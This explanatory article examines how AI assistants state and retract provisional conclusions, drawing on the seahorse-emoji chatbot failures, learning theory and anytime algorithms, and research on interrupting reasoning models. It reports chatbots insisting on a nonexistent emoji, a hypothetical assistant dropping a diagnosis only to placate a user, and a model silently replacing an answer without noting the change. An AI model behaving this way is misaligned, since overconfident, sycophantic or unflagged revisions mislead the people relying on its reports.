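# How AI assistants should present provisional conclusions they may later retract

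## What provisional conclusions and retractions are

AI assistants often state conclusions before the work or evidence behind them is complete. These conclusions are provisional, because later work may give the assistant reason to withdraw them. A retraction is an explicit acknowledgement that an earlier statement was wrong. Both are common in conversations with chatbots, which write their answers a few characters at a time and usually show the text as they write it. How assistants should make and withdraw such claims is a question for both computer science and the psychology of how people update beliefs. It also matters for AI safety, because the people who supervise AI systems read conclusions that the systems later drop.

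### The seahorse emoji

In September 2025, users of X and Reddit noticed that chatbots went wrong when asked whether there is a seahorse emoji. There isn't one. The Unicode Consortium (2026), which sets the standard for the characters that phones and computers exchange, released nine new emoji in September 2026. The list it had drawn up for that release includes a monarch butterfly and a lighthouse but no seahorse. SeahorseBench's *Seahorse Benchmark*, a site that scores models on the question, dates the viral screenshot of ChatGPT to 6 September 2025. A Reddit post from the following week got more than 18,000 upvotes in a month, according to Know Your Meme's *Asking AI if There's a Seahorse Emoji*.

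The sequence of corrections amused people. Tangermann's *ChatGPT Goes Completely Haywire* quotes a reply in which ChatGPT said that the emoji exists, presented a unicorn as the official version, wrote "oops, no wait, that's unicorn" and offered a dragon instead. In another reply, GPT-5, then the model behind ChatGPT, wrote "FINAL ACTUAL TRUE ANSWER" and gave a unicorn for the second time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 offered a unicorn and then a wave, withdrew both, apologized, and still said that the emoji was "definitely" in the standard set.

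Results varied between systems and between runs. heise's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* describes a test in which GPT-5 went through a similar loop but eventually reached the right answer and suggested combining existing emoji. In the same test, Meta AI and Google's Gemini answered correctly from the start. Gemini did not always answer correctly, though. Know Your Meme records a screenshot of a Gemini chatbot on Discord whose reply ended with a plea to "make it stop".

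The leading explanation comes from the AI researcher Theia Vogel, who published an analysis in 2025. It depends on how a language model turns its internal computation into text. The model has a fixed inventory of tokens, which are words, pieces of words and symbols, and it produces one token at a time. As Hugging Face's *J-Space* explains, the model keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, for each position in the text, and each layer of the network adds an update to that vector. After the last layer, a final step compares the vector with every token in the inventory and converts the resulting scores into probabilities. If *h* is the finished vector and *u*ₜ is the vector for token *t*, then

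P(*t*) = exp(*u*ₜ · *h*) / Σₛ exp(*u*ₛ · *h*),

where the sum runs over all tokens *s*. The probabilities always add up to one, so some token always comes out, however poor the best match is.

Vogel used the logit lens, which applies this final step to the vector at an earlier layer to show the computation before it is complete. *The Model Has No Seahorse* (Spicker, 2026) reports that, in her analysis, the late layers contain something like "seahorse" combined with "emoji". The corresponding combination for a horse leads to the horse emoji, but no token or sequence of tokens exists for a seahorse emoji, so the model outputs the nearest match. Science Surf's *Is there a seahorse emoji?* quotes a short version of the explanation in which the nearest match is a fish.

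The model then bases its next token on text that includes the wrong emoji. When "the seahorse emoji is" is followed by a unicorn, a correction is likely to come next. But the correction covers only the unicorn. The claim that a seahorse emoji exists is still in the text, so the model tries to produce it again and the cycle repeats.

This explains the wrong symbols well but the initial "yes" much less well. No model has a seahorse token, yet some models answered correctly, and a model that begins with "no" never has to output the missing symbol. Vogel had two guesses about the source of the mistaken belief, quoted in duncan.dev's *llms and the seahorse emoji*. The training data may contain the recollections of the many people who misremember having seen the emoji, or the models may generalise, as people do, from the many other sea animals that have one. Spicker goes too far in arguing that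 the models' knowledge of the world is correct here and that only the output channel fails. "There is a seahorse emoji" is a false statement about Unicode, which rejected a proposal for one in 2018, and it would remain false if the model had a larger vocabulary. The chatbots retracted one symbol after another but not the claim that the emoji exists.

### A running example and the basic terms

Suppose the checkout of an online shop stops working, and an engineer asks an AI assistant with access to the server logs to find the cause. The logs show hundreds of database queries that timed out. The assistant writes that the database is at fault and keeps checking. It then finds that the database replies promptly to queries from its own machine, but many packets from the shop's servers never reach it. This suggests that the fault is in the network.

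The statement about the database was a provisional claim because the engineer read it while the investigation was still open. An interim answer is the answer a system gives, or would give, if stopped before it finished, so it can exist without any reader having seen it. If the engineer had interrupted the assistant after the first log file, its interim answer would have been "the database", even if it had not yet written anything. The logit lens gives something similar for a single token by showing what the model would output if its computation ended at an earlier layer.

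A revision is any change from one answer to another, and it can be silent. For example, an assistant that has told an engineer the database is at fault might start blaming the network without mentioning the change. A retraction must acknowledge that the earlier answer was wrong. "I said the database was at fault, and that was wrong" is a retraction whether or not a new diagnosis follows. Commitment is the point after which the assistant treats a statement as settled and will not change it without new evidence. Emphatic wording, such as calling an answer "final", does not amount to commitment.

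*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang and Jia, 2025) defines retraction more narrowly, as a model's immediate acknowledgement, without any prompt from the user, that an answer it has just generated is incorrect or does not fully meet the user's requirements. In a typical test, a model asked for a politician born in New York City has answered "Hillary Clinton", who was born in Chicago, and the experimenters let it continue writing to see whether it retracts the answer. This definition suits an experiment on questions of fact, where nothing new comes to light between the answer and the retraction. It would exclude the outage case, in which the assistant learns something in the meantime. The broader definition is more useful for assistants that search, run programs or read logs.

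Three other behaviours are easy to confuse with retraction. One is hedging, which states doubt in advance, as in "probably the database, but I haven't checked the network." A hedge helps the engineer judge how far to rely on the claim at the time, but it doesn't withdraw the claim. If the database later turns out to be healthy, the assistant still needs to withdraw the claim, because the engineer may remember "the database" and forget "probably".

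Unlike retraction, self-correction aims for a correct final answer. An assistant that says "It isn't the database, and I don't yet know what it is" has retracted its diagnosis but not yet corrected it. Yang and Jia treat retraction as an important step within self-correction, but it doesn't always lead to a correct answer. In one experiment, they took school mathematics problems in which Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, had made a mistake partway through, and altered the model's internal state at that point so that it would retract. It then reached the correct answer in only 20% of these cases. A system can also correct itself without retracting anything, if it replaces the wrong diagnosis without comment.

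An assistant retracts a claim when it has a reason to think the claim is false. If it drops the claim only because a user objected, it is giving way, but it can use the same words in both cases, so someone who sees only the reply can't tell which happened. Suppose the engineer says "I'm sure it's not the database" and the assistant drops its diagnosis because of the objection alone. The assistant has given way, since no evidence about the outage has changed. The engineer's objection may, however, contain a reason to think the diagnosis is false.

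### Reasoning traces and streaming

Many current assistants run on reasoning models, which developers train to write out their working before they answer the user. This working, called the reasoning trace, may contain calculations, candidate answers, checks and abandoned ideas. The model can draw on all of it when writing the answer. Applications commonly hide the trace, collapse it behind a button or show a summary.

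The model produces its reasoning trace and its answer in the same way, token by token, with special markers separating them. The programmer Armin Ronacher describes a program that switches reasoning off by inserting the end-of-trace marker before the model has written anything, so that the model goes straight to the answer. Any false starts then appear in the answer, where the user can see them. Know Your Meme relays one writer's theory that ChatGPT had passed the seahorse question to its non-reasoning mode, which would explain why so much apparent thinking aloud ended up in the replies.

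A model can change course privately in its reasoning trace, but it may never settle on an answer. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied how Google's Gemma 4 models respond to requests for long factual lists. When they asked the 31-billion-parameter version for every episode of the television series *The Wire*, it fell into repetition in five of eight runs with reasoning on and in none of eight with reasoning off. Inside the trace, a model might repeat a phrase such as "S1E6: The Detail ... no." until it ran out of space. The researchers use the term "doom looping" only for a slower failure, in which the model spends thousands of tokens revisiting and rephrasing one uncertain fact without resolving it. They suspect that the model doesn't know the fact precisely, but their experiments do not establish the cause. When they edited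 the models to suppress the simple repetition, the remaining failures in the two larger versions shifted towards doom looping.

Streaming means showing the answer while the model is still writing it. The reader can start after a second or two instead of waiting for the whole text. However, the engineer may have read "the database is at fault" and opened a terminal before the model writes the sentence about the network. Deleting the words from the screen would not make the engineer forget them. The model also normally only adds text, so a wrong sentence remains among the words from which it computes the next one, and it can correct the error only by writing more.

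How much trouble a changed conclusion causes therefore depends on where the change happens. Suppose the assistant considers the database in its trace, then finds the lost packets and mentions only the network in its answer. The engineer has no mistaken diagnosis to unlearn. But an overseer (a person or program that reads a model's output or trace to judge whether the model is behaving well) may still see the abandoned diagnosis and have to decide what it means.

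If the assistant changes its diagnosis within the visible answer, the engineer must work out which diagnosis stands. This is easy when the next sentence corrects the first diagnosis and identifies the error, but harder when four paragraphs about database settings come before the correction. An engineer who stops reading after the first of those paragraphs will miss the correction entirely.

The change may also come after the engineer has acted. By then she has restarted the database, which kept the shop offline for another ten minutes, and told her colleagues that the database team is responsible. A retraction at this stage has to reach her colleagues and deal with the consequences of the restart, as well as give an accurate account of the network.

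### Calibration and the Brier score

Whether an assistant should have named the database depends partly on how confident it was and whether that confidence was justified. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the statements are true. If an assistant states 80% confidence in each of many diagnoses and about 80% of them are correct, it is well calibrated at that level.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950 for weather forecasts, measures the quality of stated probabilities. It is the average of (*p* − *o*)² over all forecasts, where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect.

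Suppose an assistant investigates ten outages, each time gives an 80% probability that the database is the cause, and is right eight times. The squared error is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 for each correct diagnosis and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 for each miss, so the average is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16. Had it claimed certainty every time, the squared errors would have been 0 for the correct diagnoses and 1 for the misses, and the average would have been worse, at 0.20. Now suppose it checks the network before answering, and gives the database 95% in the eight cases where the database is the cause and 5% in the other two. Every squared error is then 0.0025, and so is the average. The assistant was already well calibrated when it said 80% every time, so the improvement comes from distinguishing the two kinds of outage, which calibration alone does not measure.

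If an assistant is well calibrated, about one in five of the claims it makes with 80% confidence will be wrong, and it will have to retract those if the errors are discovered. A single retracted diagnosis therefore doesn't prove that the original confidence was too high. If someone checked all of the assistant's 80% claims and it never had to retract one, that would show it had been too cautious.

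## Procedures that are allowed to change their answer

An assistant that stayed silent until it was certain would never have to retract anything, but it would never answer some questions. Computability theory, which studies what programs can and cannot work out, has many such questions. A program can still answer some of them correctly if it may change its answer along the way. The philosopher Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold, a researcher at the company Lear Siegler, each published this idea in the same 1965 issue of *The Journal of Symbolic Logic*.

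### Putnam's trial and error predicates

An ordinary decision procedure takes an input, runs for a finite time, prints "yes" or "no" and stops. Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, relaxed these requirements. The machine may print a finite sequence of yeses and nos, and only the last one has to be correct. We also need not have a way to tell whether the machine has printed its last answer. Someone who always believes the latest answer will make a finite number of mistakes and then be right from then on, but will never be sure of having reached that point.

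The formal definition concerns predicates, which are properties that each input either has or lacks. Let *f*(*x*, *y*) be the machine's answer about input *x* at stage *y*, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". If nothing has changed since the previous stage, the machine repeats itself, so the sequence of answers never ends. *P* is a trial and error predicate if there is a computable function *f* such that, for every *x*,

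*P*(*x*) is true exactly when lim *f*(*x*, *y*) = 1 as *y* → ∞, and false exactly when the limit is 0.

Since the only values are 0 and 1, a limit of 1 just means that from some stage onwards the answer is always "yes".

Putnam proved (Theorem 1) that a predicate is a trial and error predicate exactly when it has both a Σ₂ (Sigma-2) definition and a Π₂ (Pi-2) definition. A Σ₂ definition has the form "there is an *a* such that, for every *b*, *R*(*x*, *a*, *b*) holds". A Π₂ definition has the form "for every *a* there is a *b* such that *R*(*x*, *a*, *b*) holds". In each form, *R* is a relation that a program can check.

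One half of the proof is short. If the machine always settles on an answer, *P*(*x*) is true exactly when there is a stage after which every answer is "yes", which is a Σ₂ condition. This is equivalent to every stage having a later stage with the answer "yes", which is a Π₂ condition.

For the other half, if *P* has both forms, then some number *a* supports the correct answer and has no counterexample *b*, while every candidate for the wrong answer has a counterexample. The machine lists the candidates for both answers in a fixed order, searches for counterexamples, and gives the answer that belongs to the first candidate without a known counterexample. Eventually it finds a counterexample to every bad candidate ahead of the first good one, and after that its answer never changes.

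Logicians now call this result the Limit Lemma, which *On the Arithmetical Complexity of Models* (Goldfarb, 2025) credits to Joseph Shoenfield. It also implies that no trial-and-error procedure gets "this program stops on every possible input" right in the limit for every program, because that predicate is Π₂ and has no Σ₂ definition.

### The halting problem

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program, started on a given input, will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no ordinary decision procedure answers this correctly in every case. But there is a simple trial and error procedure for it. The procedure prints "no" and starts running the program, then prints "yes" if the program stops.

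If the program stops at step 5,000, the procedure answers "no" until that step and "yes" from then on. If the program never stops, the procedure always answers "no". Either way, there is at most one mind change, the standard term in learning theory for a switch from one stated hypothesis to another.

The procedure can mark its "yes" as final, because the program has stopped and nothing later can undo that. It can't do the same for "no", since a program that has run for a million steps may stop at the next one. A better procedure could recognise some programs that run forever, such as one whose only instruction is to go back to the start. But no procedure can mark every correct "no" as final without also marking some wrong answers. If one could, anybody could solve the halting problem by waiting for the mark, which Turing proved is impossible.

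So one answer can be final while the opposite answer stays provisional, with ordinary evidence as well as with programs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) uses the example of an ornithologist who examines one raven after another. A single white raven proves that not all ravens are black, but no number of black ravens proves that they all are. Similarly, in the online shop example, one lost packet disproves the claim "The network never loses packets", but the claim stays open however many packets arrive safely. Even an assistant with 99% confidence in that claim may have to treat it as provisional, because it is the kind of claim that a later observation could always disprove.

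### Limits on the number of mind changes

Putnam also considered machines that may change their answer at most *k* times, where *k* is the same for every input, and called the resulting predicates *k*-trial predicates. Halting is a 1-trial predicate. "Program A stops and program B doesn't" is a 2-trial predicate: the machine starts with "no", switches to "yes" if A stops while B is still running, and goes back to "no" if B stops too.

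By Theorem 2, a predicate is *k*-trial for some *k* exactly when it can be built from recursively enumerable predicates using "and", "or" and "not". A predicate is recursively enumerable if a program can confirm each of its true cases, as it can confirm that another program has stopped. Goldfarb explains the connection with a machine that changes its answer at most twice. Its final answer is "yes" if it starts with "yes" and never changes, or if it changes exactly once or twice and ends on "yes". A program can confirm a change by watching for it, so these conditions combine facts a program can confirm and the negations of such facts.

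Once a 2-trial machine has changed its answer twice, its current answer must be correct. Users could not draw this conclusion if they knew only that the number of changes was finite.

Some procedures fall between having a fixed limit on mind changes and having no limit. *Guessing, Mind-changing, and the Second Ambiguous Class* (2014) attaches a counter to a guesser. The counter may never rise, and it must fall whenever the guess changes. Its values can be ordinals, which extend the whole numbers past infinity, but it still can't keep falling forever. A counter that starts at ω, the first infinite ordinal, must drop to a whole number at the first mind change. If it drops to seven, the guesser can change its guess at most seven more times. A guesser that starts at ω therefore doesn't have to set a limit until its first mind change.

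### Gold's learners and the price of silence

In *Limiting recursion* (1965), Gold studied algorithms that produce an endless sequence of guesses. Such an algorithm solves a problem in the limit if, after some finite point, all its guesses are the same and correct. In 1967 he applied the idea to learning a language. The abstract in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography describes a class of possible languages and a method of giving a learner information about an unknown language from that class. The learner identifies the language in the limit if its guesses eventually settle on the right one.

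Whether this is possible depends heavily on the information the learner gets. For example, with sets of numbers in place of languages, the unknown set might be {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, or the set of all positive whole numbers. The learner sees only members of the set, possibly with repetitions. If it sees the number 1 again and again, a reliable learner must eventually guess {1}, since that may be the set. It could then be shown 2 until it guesses {1, 2}, then 3 until it guesses {1, 2, 3}, and so on. The full sequence lists every positive whole number, but the learner keeps changing its guess and never settles on the infinite set. So no learner can reliably identify every one of these sets from their members alone.

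The difficulty disappears if an informant goes through the numbers in order and tells the learner whether each one belongs to the set. The learner can guess "all of them" until the informant reaches the first number that doesn't belong. That number determines the finite set exactly, so the learner needs to change its guess at most once.

Learning theorists also let a learner output "?", meaning that it has no hypothesis yet. By convention, the step from "?" to a first hypothesis doesn't count as a mind change. Outputting "?" therefore only delays the answer, whereas replacing a stated hypothesis adds a mind change.

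If a finite amount of evidence will settle a question, a learner can avoid changing its mind by waiting for that evidence. In *Teachers, Learners and Oracles*, Beros and de la Higuera (2015) construct sets of numbers that contain coded descriptions of themselves, with markers that show when a description is complete. A learner that waits for the complete description never changes its mind, but it may need a very large amount of data.

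Waiting before answering doesn't eliminate retractions in the halting problem. A procedure that starts with "?" must still output "no" at some point for a program that runs forever. Another program may halt just after the procedure outputs "no" for it, and the procedure then has to retract that answer. Never answering isn't a solution either. An ornithologist who refuses to generalise never changes her mind, but if all ravens are black, she never gets the right answer.

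Schulte (2001), in *The Logic of Reliable and Efficient Inquiry*, treats correct, fast and steady convergence as separate aims. These aims can conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when two explanations are equally simple and fit the evidence equally well, minimising mind changes may require having "no opinion yet". An engineer whose shop is offline may still prefer a guess.

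### Avoiding needless retractions

The philosopher Kevin Kelly, later with Konstantin Genin, built an account of good inquiry on the difference between avoidable and unavoidable changes of mind. In *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*, Kelly (2005) argues that people should prefer simple theories, even though the truth may be complex, because this preference minimises reversals of opinion on the way to the truth.

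Suppose the shop has three servers and the engineer asks how many are faulty. A faulty server will eventually drop a packet, perhaps much later, and a healthy one never will. The assistant can always answer with the number of servers that have dropped a packet so far. This answer starts at zero and changes at most three times.

No reliable method can guarantee fewer than three changes. While the logs are clean, the true answer may be zero, so any reliable method must eventually output "zero". A server can then drop a packet, and the others can behave perfectly until the method outputs "one". The same thing can happen twice more. *Causal Conclusions that Flip Repeatedly and Their Justification* (2012) has a similar result for inferring causes from statistical samples, where in some cases a reliable method is very likely to adopt one theory after another as the sample grows. Counting a method's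 retractions is therefore little help in judging it unless one also knows how many the problem makes unavoidable.

Suppose the assistant says "one" before any server has dropped a packet. If the logs stay clean, it must eventually change its answer to "zero". The three servers can then fail one at a time, forcing three more changes, for a total of four. If exactly one server is faulty, the assistant starts with the true answer, switches to a false one and then returns to the true one. Genin and Kelly call a change from a true hypothesis to a false one a regressive mind change, and they regard it as worse than a change from one false hypothesis to another.

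Genin and Kelly, in *Theory Choice, Theory Change, and Inductive Truth-Conduciveness*, count *P* as simpler than *Q* if, when *P* is true, *Q* is false but no evidence will ever refute it. "No server is faulty" is simpler than "one server is faulty" because clean logs never rule out a fault that has yet to show. The comparison depends on the possible evidence, not on the wording of the hypotheses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports their theorem that any method that never returns to a hypothesis it has abandoned must always choose a simplest hypothesis compatible with the evidence.

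Philosophers still use the approach. *Topological Semantics for Common Inductive Knowledge* (2026) models people with different "switching tolerances", or limits on how often they are willing to change their minds.

The argument concerns the worst case, and some objections focus on this. If past records show that one of the three servers nearly always turns out to be faulty, "one" is a better first guess than "zero" and will usually lead to fewer retractions. Fitzpatrick (2013) points out in *Kelly on Ockham's Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency* that Kelly doesn't claim that simplicity minimises the expected number of retractions. Kelly later extended the theorem to the expected retractions of methods that make random choices, but that expectation averages over the method's own choices, not over how common different faults are.

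Fitzpatrick's more damaging objection is that Kelly's argument shows that a strategy leads to the truth by a short route, but gives no reason to expect the strategy's current theory to predict tomorrow's events any better than its unrefuted rivals. People stake their lives on such predictions, for example that an aircraft which is safe by accepted aerodynamics will stay in the air tomorrow. Kelly could reply that nobody has justified this confidence, because nobody has solved the problem of induction. Fitzpatrick answers that an account of scientific method which leaves out this confidence is still inadequate.

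This objection is hard to answer for an assistant that people rely on. Before restarting a server, the engineer needs calibrated confidence in the diagnosis, and she can't work out how likely it is to be right from knowing that the assistant can change its diagnosis only a few times. The argument does support a more modest rule, that an assistant shouldn't assert something it will have to retract even if the evidence keeps looking exactly as it does now.

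The mathematics has limits too. The notebook *Occam's Razor* finds some of these theorems' definitions of "complexity" and "faster" less than compelling, though it expects the difficulty to be solvable. The basic theorems also need evidence that can refute a hypothesis outright, which statistical evidence rarely does. For statistical settings, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the probability that a method gives the right answer, which can fall as data accumulate. In its example, a trial of 1,000 patients has a 90% chance of detecting that a vaccine works, but a trial of 1,500 analysed the same way has only an 80% chance. Genin showed in 2018 that in many situations there are methods that keep such drops below a chosen size.

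A mind-change bound covers only the number of retractions. The theorem that Kelly extended also covers their timing, and the preference for simplicity does better by that measure too, because it leads to earlier retractions. But neither result accounts for what an assistant's reader has done before a retraction, such as restarting the database.

### Language models have no guarantee of converging

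The last answer from Putnam's machine is correct by definition, but a chatbot can stop writing after a wrong answer. The seahorse replies contained several answers in a row, and some ended on a wrong one.

A language model that could write forever might also never settle on an answer. It computes each token from a limited window of text, and there are only finitely many possible windows. If it always picks the most probable token, it must eventually return to an earlier window, and from then on its output repeats. The repeating passage may contain only "yes", or it may alternate between "yes" and "no". If the model picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, as chat assistants commonly do, it may change its answer at any point.

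Carefully defined procedures can also fail to settle. *Trial and Error Mathematics* (Amidei, Andrews and colleagues, 2018) studies systems that adopt axioms one at a time and revise them when a contradiction appears. A system's provisional theses are those it accepts at a given stage, and its final theses are those it accepts from some stage onwards. In one type of system, when a contradiction appears, the system replaces the axiom at the earliest position where the contradiction arises and clears every later position. If it keeps replacing the axiom at one position forever, no later position ever settles. The doom looping in the Gemma 4 models is outwardly similar, since the model keeps returning to one uncertain fact and doesn't get to the rest of the list.

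*Language Generation in the Limit* brings Gold's framework closer to what language models do. Its algorithm must eventually reach a point after which it produces only new, valid strings from an unknown language, but it doesn't have to identify the language. This is possible in the limit far more widely than identification, which is possible only in highly constrained cases. The result concerns an idealised algorithm and valid strings, so it doesn't show that a trained model's answers to a factual question will converge on the truth.

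A program around the model can provide a guarantee that the model lacks. For example, a script could display "no lost packets so far" and switch permanently to "packets lost" when the first one disappears. The display would change at most once, whatever the model writes about it. But the engineer has to act in ten minutes, and she can't tell from convergence in the limit how good the answer will be by then. Anytime algorithms address this problem by returning a usable answer whenever someone stops them.

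## Answers from algorithms and models that are stopped early

The term "anytime algorithm" comes from Dean and Boddy (1988), who studied robots whose time to think varies from one situation to the next in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*. In their main example, a robot stands beside a conveyor belt that is partly hidden by a partition. Someone behind the partition puts objects on the belt at irregular intervals, and the robot has to classify each one after it comes into view and before it reaches the end. Analyzing the image for longer makes a correct classification more likely, but a correct answer is useless once the object has gone.

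An anytime algorithm suits this task because it returns some answer whenever the robot stops it, and its answers improve with time in a regular way. The robot can also suspend and resume it with almost no overhead.

### Interruptible and contract algorithms

Some algorithms give better answers with more time, but the amount of time must be set in advance. In *Composing Real-Time Systems*, Russell and Zilberstein (1991) called these contract algorithms, and used "interruptible" for algorithms that can be stopped without warning and still give an answer. Suppose an assistant has exactly ten minutes to diagnose the shop's outage. It might spend eight minutes collecting logs from every server and two minutes comparing them. That plan is sensible if it has the full ten minutes, but an engineer who stops it after five gets no diagnosis. If she might stop it at any moment, the assistant should check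 the most likely cause first.

A simple schedule turns a contract algorithm into an interruptible one. The system runs it with a limit of one minute, then again with limits of two, four and eight minutes, and keeps the answer from the last completed run. The worst moment to interrupt is just before a run finishes. Just before the end of the eight-minute run, for example, nearly fifteen minutes have passed and the available answer comes from the four-minute run. After the first minute, the available answer always comes from a run that lasted more than a quarter of the elapsed time. Zilberstein et al., in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms*, worked out the best sequences of runs, with and without information about when the deadline is likely to fall.

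Each run in the schedule starts from scratch and may reach a different diagnosis, so an engineer who sees every completed answer could see three revisions in fifteen minutes.

### Performance profiles and when to stop

A performance profile gives the expected quality of an algorithm's answer as a function of how long the algorithm has run. Dean and Boddy drew profiles of several shapes. In one, the answer is useless until a fixed time and then as good as it will ever be. In another, quality rises steeply at first and then more and more slowly, a pattern they called diminishing returns.

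*Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) distinguishes three measures of an answer's quality: the probability that it is correct, its closeness to the exact answer, and its level of detail. An assistant can add detail to a correct answer without retracting it. For example, it might first place a fault "somewhere between the shop's servers and the database" and later name a particular switch between them. If it had first named the database, it would have to retract that when it named the switch.

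A developer can estimate a profile by running the assistant on many past outages, stopping it at different times and recording how often it was right. Suppose the second column below shows the results, and a wrong diagnosis leads to a useless restart that keeps the shop offline for ten extra minutes.

| Minutes of checking | Chance the diagnosis is right | Expected minutes lost to a useless restart | Checking plus expected loss |
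|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 65% | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 77% | 2.3 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 84% | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 88% | 1.2 | 6.2 |

The assistant should answer after three minutes, because the third minute of checking reduces the expected loss by 1.2 minutes but the fourth reduces it by only 0.7, less than the minute it takes. Dean and Boddy give the same rule for a robot that only has to minimise its total thinking and acting time. It should stop thinking when another second of thought no longer saves at least a second of action.

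The best stopping point depends on how much time an error would waste as well as on the profile. If a useless restart took thirty minutes, even the fifth minute of checking would be worthwhile, because it would lower the chance of that restart by four percentage points and so save 1.2 minutes on average. If the restart took only two minutes, the assistant should answer after the first minute of checking.

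Looking one minute ahead works here because the returns diminish, but it fails for a test that produces nothing until it finishes. Suppose the assistant is 50% sure and could become 95% sure by recording network traffic for three minutes. The recording would save an expected 4.5 minutes, more than the three it takes, but its first minute alone saves nothing, so an assistant that looks only one minute ahead would never start it.

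Dean and Boddy also considered a world that changes while the robot is thinking. The robot's sensor readings go out of date, so thinking longer can make its answer worse. A diagnosis based on five-minute-old logs can be wrong for the same reason.

### What a profile leaves out

Using the profile above, the assistant could tell the engineer, "My diagnoses at this stage are right about 77% of the time, and two more minutes would raise that to about 88%." This is more useful than "probably the database" because she can weigh the improvement against what she would lose by waiting, which the assistant may not know.

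The profile doesn't show her how likely the diagnosis is to change. Suppose that over 100 outages the assistant is right 77 times after three minutes and 88 times after five. It might keep all 77 correct diagnoses and correct 11 of the wrong ones, so that only 11 answers change. Or it could correct all 23 wrong diagnoses and abandon 12 correct ones, so that 35 change. The profile is identical in both cases, but the second includes 12 unjustified flips, in which the assistant replaces a correct answer with an incorrect one.

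Some algorithms can ensure that their answer never gets worse as they run. A route planner, for example, can measure the length of each route it finds and keep the shortest. An assistant usually has no comparable way to measure whether a diagnosis is correct, so its latest answer may be worse than the one before.

A profile also averages over different kinds of case. For example, half of the outages might produce an error message that names the cause. After three minutes, the assistant might be right about 99% of those and 55% of the rest. The average of 77% is far too low for outages with such a message and far too high for the others. The assistant should use a profile for the kind of outage it is diagnosing, if there are enough past cases to estimate one.

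### Interrupting reasoning models

The design of a language model doesn't guarantee that its answers improve as its reasoning trace gets longer, so researchers have to test this. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) let each model finish a problem once to measure the length of its full trace. They then cut the trace at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of that length and made the model continue from the cut.

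The main results are for Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral Small 1.2. Further tests used larger and smaller models from the same families, as well as models from the DeepSeek-R1 and Nemotron families. All of these models have public weights. The experiment requires access to the trace while the model is writing it, which commercial services don't offer. The problems came from GSM8K (school word problems), MATH-500 (harder mathematics), the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests for strong secondary-school students, and LiveCodeBench (programming).

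A hard interrupt inserts the marker that ends the reasoning trace, so the model has to answer from the work it has done. A stricter version also inserts the start of the answer, such as the opening of the box for the final number, so that the model can't reason further before answering. A soft interrupt adds a note that the user wants an answer as soon as possible, but lets the model keep reasoning.

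After hard interrupts, models were generally more accurate the longer the trace they had written. Wu and colleagues call this almost anytime behaviour. Exceptions included some coding tasks, on which Magistral did slightly better when interrupted late than when it finished.

The average rise hides large differences between problems. Wu and colleagues grouped the AIME problems by the length of the full trace, as a rough measure of difficulty. For the three main models, interruption had almost no effect on the problems with the shortest traces. Accuracy was low on the problems with the longest traces, even without interruption. Early interruption reduced accuracy most on the problems with traces of intermediate length. An interim answer to an easy problem is therefore often as good as the final one, while more reasoning may not correct a wrong answer to a very hard problem.

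A live system couldn't use the main curves directly as performance profiles, because nobody can locate the 30% point of a trace until the model has finished it. The researchers also sorted the AIME runs by absolute length and found the same general trends.

### Reasoning leakage, panic and self-doubt

Accuracy rose roughly as expected, but the models didn't always stop on request. On AIME and LiveCodeBench, early hard interrupts could make the answer up to ten times as long as usual because the model continued reasoning in it. Wu and colleagues call this reasoning leakage. In one programming task, the model filled its code with comments that reasoned back and forth about the algorithm, including "So I'm stuck again." Forcing an immediate answer usually made replies to mathematics problems shorter but less accurate. It had little effect on programming, where the model could still reason in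 comments.

Leakage makes the user wait longer than she asked to. It also distorts charts of accuracy against reasoning length, because these normally count only the tokens in the trace, not the reasoning that has moved into the answer.

A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, sometimes answered first and reasoned afterwards. In one problem, Chris is 4, Ben is "two times older" than Chris and Caroline is "three times older" than Ben. Forced to give Caroline's age early, the model put 12 in the answer box. It then worked through the problem step by step, arrived at 24 and put that in a second box without noting the change. A program that reads only the first box would miss the correct answer.

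Soft interrupts caused a different failure, which Wu and colleagues call panic, where the model ends its reasoning after using less than 1% of the space it has left. On AIME, GPT-OSS-20B panicked in 27% of runs when the request came 10% of the way through the trace, 31% at the 30% point, 19% at the halfway point and 5% at the 90% point. On LiveCodeBench, the rate was between 5% and 8%. In a comparison of model sizes, the rate was higher for GPT-OSS-120B (52.8%) than for the 20B version (30.7%).

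Requests for speed had little effect on accuracy in easy tasks but reduced it by up to 30% in hard ones. The researchers attribute as much as 80% of that loss to panic. They define panic by speed alone, so the definition can include a model that stops quickly because it has already solved the problem. Their hand labels agreed with the 1% rule in 90% of 50 runs.

One of their examples shows how a rushed answer can be worse than the work behind it. The task was to find the probability that a lottery player who has won some prize has won the grand prize. GPT-OSS had already found that 115 of the 210 possible draws win a prize, and was checking this when it was asked to speed up. It ended its reasoning and correctly set up the division of 1/210 by 115/210, but gave the result as 1/105 instead of 1/115.

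The third failure, self-doubt, appeared when the researchers gave the model an altered version of a problem and later inserted a correction that restored the original. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the correction came late. Models often treated the correction as suspect and continued with the altered version, despite instructions to expect updates. Self-doubt accounted for roughly 80% of the errors when the interruption came at the 30% point, though GPT-OSS rarely showed it.

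The researchers then followed the correction with a sentence, written in the model's voice, saying it had verified that the update came from the user. This removed the problem on GSM8K and MATH-500 and reduced it on AIME and LiveCodeBench. Sending the correction as a new user message also worked better than inserting it into the trace without explanation. Part of the problem may therefore be that the correction appeared in the middle of the model's own reasoning, where users don't normally write.

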